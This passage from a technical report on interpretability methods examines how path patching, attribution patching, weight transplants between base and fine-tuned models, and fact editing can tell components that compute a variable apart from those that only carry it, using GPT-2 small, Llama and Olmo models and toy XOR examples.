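The rise could occur even if head 9.6 uses the signal, because the patch affects everything after the receiver. If head 9.6 copies "Mary" less, negative heads may also suppress "Mary" less, and backup heads may copy it more. Measuring head 9.6's attention in the patched run would show more directly whether the signal affects where the head attends.

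### MLPs inside "direct" paths

Wang and colleagues call a path direct if it passes through no other attention head. It may still pass through MLPs, because step 2 of the procedure recomputes them. So when a path appears to show one head sending a variable to another, an MLP on that path may be computing the variable.

The problem occurs in the XOR network when M is the sender, R's value input at position 2 is the receiver, (1, 0) is the original prompt, and (0, 0) is the new one.

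| MLP during the patch | What the MLP writes | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Free to respond | $V = 0$ | −1 |
| Frozen | $V = 1$ | +1 |

When the MLP is free to recompute, the patch has its full effect, as it would if M sent $V$ directly to R. Freezing the MLP removes the effect, because M supplies only $a$, which R does not read.

In GPT-2 small, a "direct" path from head 0.1 to head 7.3 can pass through seven MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP except the first, but not after they removed all the later ones together. They left the role of the MLPs for later work.

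The signal test counts against the possibility that head 0.1 only delivers the earlier name and an MLP then compares it with the current one. Changing the name in the outputs of the earlier heads would create a mismatch with the "John" already at that position, but it had little effect on the answer. An MLP could still strengthen the position signal or convert it into a form that the S-inhibition heads can use.

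Bayat Makou and colleagues' software has an option to freeze MLPs while recording the receiver's input. Running a path patch with and without this option shows whether the effect depends on MLPs. If it does, patching from the sender to each MLP, and from each MLP to the receiver, can narrow down which ones matter.

### Limits of path-level tests

#### The number of paths

In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 26 options per layer, or about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, before we distinguish between token positions.

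Working backwards from the output avoids most of this search, because at each step the experimenter tests only the possible senders to receivers already found. But this method can miss a whole branch if the branch's last component appears unimportant, as a dormant backup does.

Circuits can also be found by automated search. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the best methods either estimated effects from gradients or learned which connections to keep. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a simpler search on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", adding heads in order of their individual effects. Paths through 2 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small explained 72.8% of the number's effect on the output, and paths through 8 heads explained 98.0%.

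Such a set may be sufficient without being complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where any majority explains the outcome perfectly, so the search can leave out the others.

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) developed a search that finds the strongest paths without listing them all. The search ran on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ paths. They measured paths with gradients and tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the retina, so it is still unclear how useful it is for transformers.

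#### Interactions between paths

The effect of one path can depend on the value carried by another. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $d = a + b - ab$, where an intermediate unit $c$ supplies the product $ab$. When both inputs are 1, the output is also 1. The table shows what happens if we set individual paths from $a$ to zero.

| Path set to zero | Output | Change |
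|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $d$ | 0 | −1 |
| $a$ to $c$ to $d$ | 2 | +1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Patching $a$ as a whole would suggest that it has no effect, but patching its paths separately reveals two effects that cancel. However, the effect of the path through $c$ depends on $b$. If the path from $b$ to $c$ is already at zero, the product is zero and changing the path from $a$ makes no difference.

A path patch in an otherwise normal run measures only one of these situations. With $k$ paths, each path has $2^{k-1}$ possible contexts, depending on which of the others are patched. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that, in this example, equals the average effect over all contexts. By this measure, the path from $a$ through $c$ contributes −0.5, and the four paths' contributions add up to the output of 1. Patching each path alone gives contributions of 1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to 0.

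The average is a better way to divide up the output, but it hides evidence about computing. The contribution of −0.5 is the average of an effect that is −1 when $b$ also reaches $c$ and 0 when it does not. This dependence shows that $c$ combines the two inputs. Reporting separate results for each combination of a component's main inputs is a better way to find out whether the component computes.

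#### Mixed activations

A path patch alters one of the receiver's inputs while its other inputs still come from the original prompt. In the tests on the S-inhibition heads, for example, the position signal sometimes pointed to "Mary" while the name signal still pointed to "John". The two signals agree on ordinary sentences of this kind, so the patched model may behave in ways it normally would not.

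Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a value can harm a model. The replacement deletes information, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average.

For the typical component in GPT-2 small on the name task, replacing the output with this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33.0% as much as using its average, and 88.9% as much as using values from matched prompts that contain other names. Replacing a single component with values from matched prompts therefore causes little avoidable damage. The difference was much larger when Li and Janson removed everything outside a circuit.

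Mueller and colleagues mention a common defence of patching from real prompts, which is that components take only values they would actually produce. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found an example of this benefit. When they added noise to the input of head 5.6 in GPT-2 small, the probability that the model would complete a number prompt with another number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used values from a prompt containing a different number, the probability was 88.0%.

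This defence applies to the inserted value, but not to its combination with the values around it. The combination is less of a concern if it also occurs naturally. In the XOR network, combining $a = 0$ from one prompt with $b = 0$ from another gives the MLP the same input as the ordinary prompt (0, 0). If such a prompt exists, the experimenter can check whether the patched component behaves the same way on that prompt.

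#### Errors from gradient approximations

Testing many paths exactly takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient of the output. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from its original value to the patched one. This assumption is least reliable where later components combine variables nonlinearly.

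We can write XOR as $V = a + b - 2ab$. If we replace both bits at once, changing (0, 0) to (1, 1), $V$ doesn't change. But the gradient at (0, 0) is 1 for each bit, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2. In a same-value test, this error would lead us to conclude wrongly that the patched state carries something other than what determines $V$.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error in real models to the response of the later network, and corrects for it with a second-order term:

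$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, and $\nabla M$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the output measure. In the XOR example, the extra term is −2, which makes the estimate exact.

The correction worked well for name identification in GPT-2 small, where applying it in five steps reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18.07% to 2.97% of the range of true effects. It helped much less with factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, where the error fell from 53.19% to 48.69%.

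Attribution patching misjudged some heads, including 4.11, a previous-token head in the circuit described by Wang and colleagues. It ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In that circuit, its signal has to pass through induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers before it reaches the output, so the response could become nonlinear at many points. These experiments measured whole components, and the errors for single paths could be larger or smaller.

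## Tests on the weights

A component can score highly in activation patching by gathering or amplifying earlier signals, even if its own weights do not implement the ability under study. To test whether they do, some researchers change the component's weights and keep its input fixed, so any change in its output must come from the weights.

The methods below change or swap parts of a model and measure what happens. The name movers' copy scores also come from weights, but calculating them doesn't require changing the model.

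### Transplanting weights from a fine-tuned model

*Weight Patching* compares a base model with a version of the same model that has had further training to follow instructions. Both have the same architecture, so every head and neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Run the base model on a prompt that includes an instruction, such as to write the whole answer in capital letters.
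2. Replace the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with those of its counterpart in the tuned model.
3. Run the same prompt again and measure how much closer the base model comes to the tuned one.

Whether a model follows an instruction depends on the whole answer, so the logit of a single token is a poor measure. The researchers use an internal direction instead. They run the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and average the difference between the residual states at one chosen layer and position, called the anchor. Let $v$ be this average difference, and let $F(M,x)$ be the similarity between $v$ and the anchor state of model $M$ on prompt $x$. The weight score of component $c$ is

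$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\text{ weights}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\text{ weights}}$ is the base model with the tuned weights of $c$. Suppose the similarity is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one. If a transplant raises it from 0.2 to 0.3, the score is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25.

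For comparison, the researchers also transplant activations. They run both models on the same prompt and insert the tuned model's output for $c$ into the base model:

$$E_a(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\text{ activation}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

The two formulas differ only in what the base model receives. A transplanted activation includes the effect of all the earlier weights that training changed, while transplanted weights act on the base model's own activations.

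### When the two rankings differ

The rankings can differ, for example when ten MLPs each write a tenth of a signal and a head copies the total. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the MLPs, which write nothing in the base model.

| Transplanted component | Activation score | Weight score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten MLPs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The head | 1 | 0 |

The head has the highest activation score and the lowest weight score. Its output in the tuned model contains the whole signal, but its weights are the same in both models, and in the base model it has no signal to copy. A high activation score with a low weight score therefore suggests that a component passes on a change made elsewhere. It could also mean that the component's new weights work only in combination with other changes.

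*Weight Patching* calls components with high weight scores "candidate source-side carriers". In this report's terms, they are candidate computing components, so "source components" is a clearer name.

### The reported order of components

The researchers tested three pairs of Llama models on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks covered capital letters, commas, titles, sections, quotation marks and highlighted numbered sections. The other IFEval tasks gave directions too weak for reliable analysis.

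To choose the anchor layer, they added $v$ to the base model's state at different layers and looked for the layer where this best restored instruction following. It lay in the middle or later part of each model. Testing every neuron exactly was too slow, so they mostly ranked neurons with a gradient estimate:

$$E_w(c) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p\, \partial F/\partial\theta_p}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

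Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change in weight $p$ from fine-tuning, and the gradient comes from the base model. The table shows how many top-ranked components the estimate and exact transplants have in common.

| Model | Layers | Anchor layer | Top 20 heads shared | Top 1,000 neurons shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 17 | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20 | 67.5% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 27 | 66% | 49% |

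For the largest model, the exact neuron test took about 20 days and the estimate took 28 seconds. The neuron rankings are therefore less certain than the head rankings, especially in the two larger models.

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, the components with high activation scores were mostly middle-layer heads and nearby neurons. Those with high weight scores were more often neurons in early layers, and few components scored high on both. The researchers then removed groups of components from the tuned model, or copied their tuned weights into the base model.

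| Group | Effect of removal | Recovery after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Early neurons with high weight scores | Stronger drop than for the middle heads | Much stronger than for the middle heads |
| Middle heads with high activation scores | Sharp drop | Limited |
| Heads after the anchor | Important in some cases | Weak |
| Neurons after the anchor | Rapid collapse | Large |

*Weight Patching* infers from these results that early neurons supply features of the instruction, middle heads aggregate these features and route them into the direction $v$, and later neurons turn the result into output. The important heads also attend more to the instruction than their counterparts in the base model do, which fits a routing role.

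The contrast between heads and neurons is less clear than the table suggests. In Llama-3.2-3B, a given percentage of the neurons contains about four times as many transplanted weights as the same percentage of the heads. Neurons may therefore restore more than heads partly because the experiment changes more of the model when it transplants neurons.

The researchers also looked for neurons that supply the middle heads. For each of the 20 heads with the highest activation scores, they selected the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes most improved the head's input, as estimated from the gradient. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, matched those that weight patching had found directly. This is far above chance, but some overlap is built in because the tracing score multiplies the same weight changes by the part of the gradient that passes through the head's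 input.

### Does a source component compute?

Fine-tuning can improve a behaviour by changing a component that only moves information. In the XOR network, the MLP computes $V$, while heads M and R only carry information. Suppose the tuned network works, but in the base network one or two components write 0. Each cell of the table lists the scores for M, the MLP and R, in that order, on the input (1, 0), measured by logit difference.

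| What fine-tuning repaired | Weight scores | Activation scores |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| M | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| R | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| MLP and R | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

If fine-tuning repaired only the MLP, the weight score distinguishes the component that computes $V$ from the head that carries it, which activation patching cannot do. If it repaired only M, then M gets the high weight score, even though M only carries $a$ and the MLP computes $V$ with weights that fine-tuning did not change. This result looks like the reported sequence, in which an early component has a high weight score and later ones have high scores only under activation patching.

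The last row shows the problem of joint changes. Transplanting either the MLP or R alone does not restore the answer, but transplanting both would. *Weight Patching* reports a related pattern among early neurons, where no single neuron accounts for the behaviour but removing a fairly small group can make performance collapse.

A weight score therefore locates a change that matters, which may be in computing or in transport. It cannot locate an ability the base model already had, because unchanged weights always score 0. *Weight Patching* acknowledges that its findings concern the difference between two models and depend on the size of the units it transplants.

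#### Only part of each head

For a neuron, the method transplants all the weights that determine its input and output. For a head, it transplants only the query and output weights, because in many recent models several heads share key and value weights, and replacing those would change more than one head. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 24 heads share 8 sets of key and value weights.

Transplanting only some of a head's weights can make the head look less important. Suppose the strength of copying is the product of a value weight and an output weight. If fine-tuning raises both from 1 to 2, the strength rises from 1 to 4. Transplanting only the output weight raises it to 2, which closes a third of the gap. If fine-tuning changed only the value weight, transplanting the output weight closes none of the gap. Queries and keys interact in a similar way, so a partial transplant may produce an attention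 pattern that occurs in neither model.

This choice could partly explain the finding that sources are mostly neurons. Llama-2-13B has separate key and value weights for every head, so a full transplant there would be a useful check.

#### The chosen direction

A component after layer 17 in Llama-3.2-3B cannot change a state at layer 17, so its anchor score is exactly 0. For these later components, the researchers measured how closely the next-token probabilities matched the tuned model's. The division between forming the instruction and carrying it out therefore depends partly on where they placed the anchor.

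The score also averages only over prompts that contain the instruction, so a neuron that writes $v$ on every prompt would score highly without detecting the instruction. Running the same transplant on prompts without the instruction would reveal this, since a neuron that detects the instruction should have much less effect there.

Restoring the 2,000 early neurons found for one task usually helped most on that task. This is evidence against the explanation that restoring them improves how the model processes instructions in general, but not against the explanation that these neurons always write the direction for capital letters.

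#### Evidence from the parts of a neuron

Some further evidence does favour computing. Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, called gate and up, and one set of output weights, called down. For an input $x$, its output is

$$\text{SiLU}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w_{\text{up}})\; w_{\text{down}}$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function. The gate and up weights determine when the neuron is active and how strongly, while the down weights determine the direction it writes in.

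Ranking neurons by the gate or up weights alone reproduced much of the full ranking, but ranking by the down weights alone worked much less well. Restoration was strongest when the researchers combined the gate and up weights. The important changes therefore seem to affect what activates the neurons more than what they output, as we would expect if the neurons had learned to detect something new. However, stronger input weights could also amplify a signal that was already readable. Comparing linear readouts of $v$ before and after the transplanted neurons would help distinguish these possibilities.

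*Weight Patching* also used the scores to merge models with different skills. At each component, the model with the higher score contributed more to the merged weights. Merging a coding model with an instruction-following model this way gave an IFEval accuracy of 53.97%, compared with 40.30% for a simple average of the weights. This shows that the scores identify useful weights, but weights could also be useful because they help carry information rather than compute it.

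### Passing activations between checkpoints

Researchers can also swap whole blocks of weights between two related models. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this with two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from the end of supervised fine-tuning and the other the final model after preference training and reinforcement learning. The task was addition with written reasoning, and the variable of interest was the carried digit, the 0 or 1 that passes from one column of a sum to the next.

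Dalton treated the layers before a chosen boundary as a writer and those after it as a reader. At the boundary, the writer's states for a short span of text replaced the reader's own. Pairing writers and readers from two checkpoints gives four tests, which can in principle show whether later training changed how the model represents the carried digit. If it did, each reader should respond best to states from its own checkpoint.

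The inserted states came from a matched problem with the opposite carried digit. Let $m(h)$ be the log-probability of the digit that this swap predicts, minus that of the original digit, when the reader receives states $h$. The measured effect is

$$\Delta = m(h_{\text{opposite digit}}) - m(h_{\text{same problem}})$$

The second term removes any disturbance that comes simply from joining two checkpoints.

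Dalton tried 31 boundaries and three span lengths on 16 problems, then chose the eight tokens just before the calculation of the target column. On 64 new problems, with the boundary at layer 27 of 32, the average effect was close to zero, at −0.006 nats (units of log-probability) for the earlier checkpoint and −0.016 for the final one. The patch never produced the complete answer that the swap predicted.

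On 15 pairs of naturally written solutions, the effects on the target digit at layer 27 were positive for all four combinations, ranging from 0.21 to 0.38 nats. But these results were exploratory, and the effects on the complete answer were only 0.02 to 0.10. There was no clear advantage when a reader received states written by its own checkpoint (estimated advantage −0.025 nats, 95% confidence interval −0.084 to 0.030).

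These results provide little evidence about whether the two checkpoints compute the carried digit differently, because the patch did not reliably control the digit even within one checkpoint. Linear probes did find some information about the digit. At the end of the prompt, they were about 71% accurate for the earlier checkpoint and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The model may use information that is spread over more tokens or layers than the patch replaced, or that takes a form the patch did not isolate.

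Even a successful transfer would not have shown which component computes the digit, because a writer that ends at layer 27 contains everything up to that point, which is a large part of the network.

### Editing facts

Another way to test a location is to rewrite a fact there. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose middle-layer MLPs in which to edit facts, and the edits worked well. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023). They studied 652 facts in GPT-J and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The average was 99% at layer 6, the standard choice, and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding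 the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Editing success varies so little within most layers that tracing could explain little of the variation beyond what the choice of layer already explained. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, and adding tracing still raised the share explained by at most 3.2 percentage points.

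This does not show that the tracing results are wrong or that the traced MLPs only carry facts. A model may retrieve a fact at one layer, and an edit at another may override it. The edit can make an MLP produce the new answer from the subject's name even if that MLP played no part in recalling the old one. A successful edit therefore cannot confirm that a traced layer computes the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. They interpret tracing as evidence of where a model carries information, not of where to intervene.

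Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthen this objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted alignment training to find the best edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In one example where edits seemed to give strong evidence for a location, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

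Weight patching is less vulnerable to this problem because it inserts weights that the tuned model already has, rather than searching for whichever change works best. A high score therefore shows that part of the actual training change can help produce the measured state.
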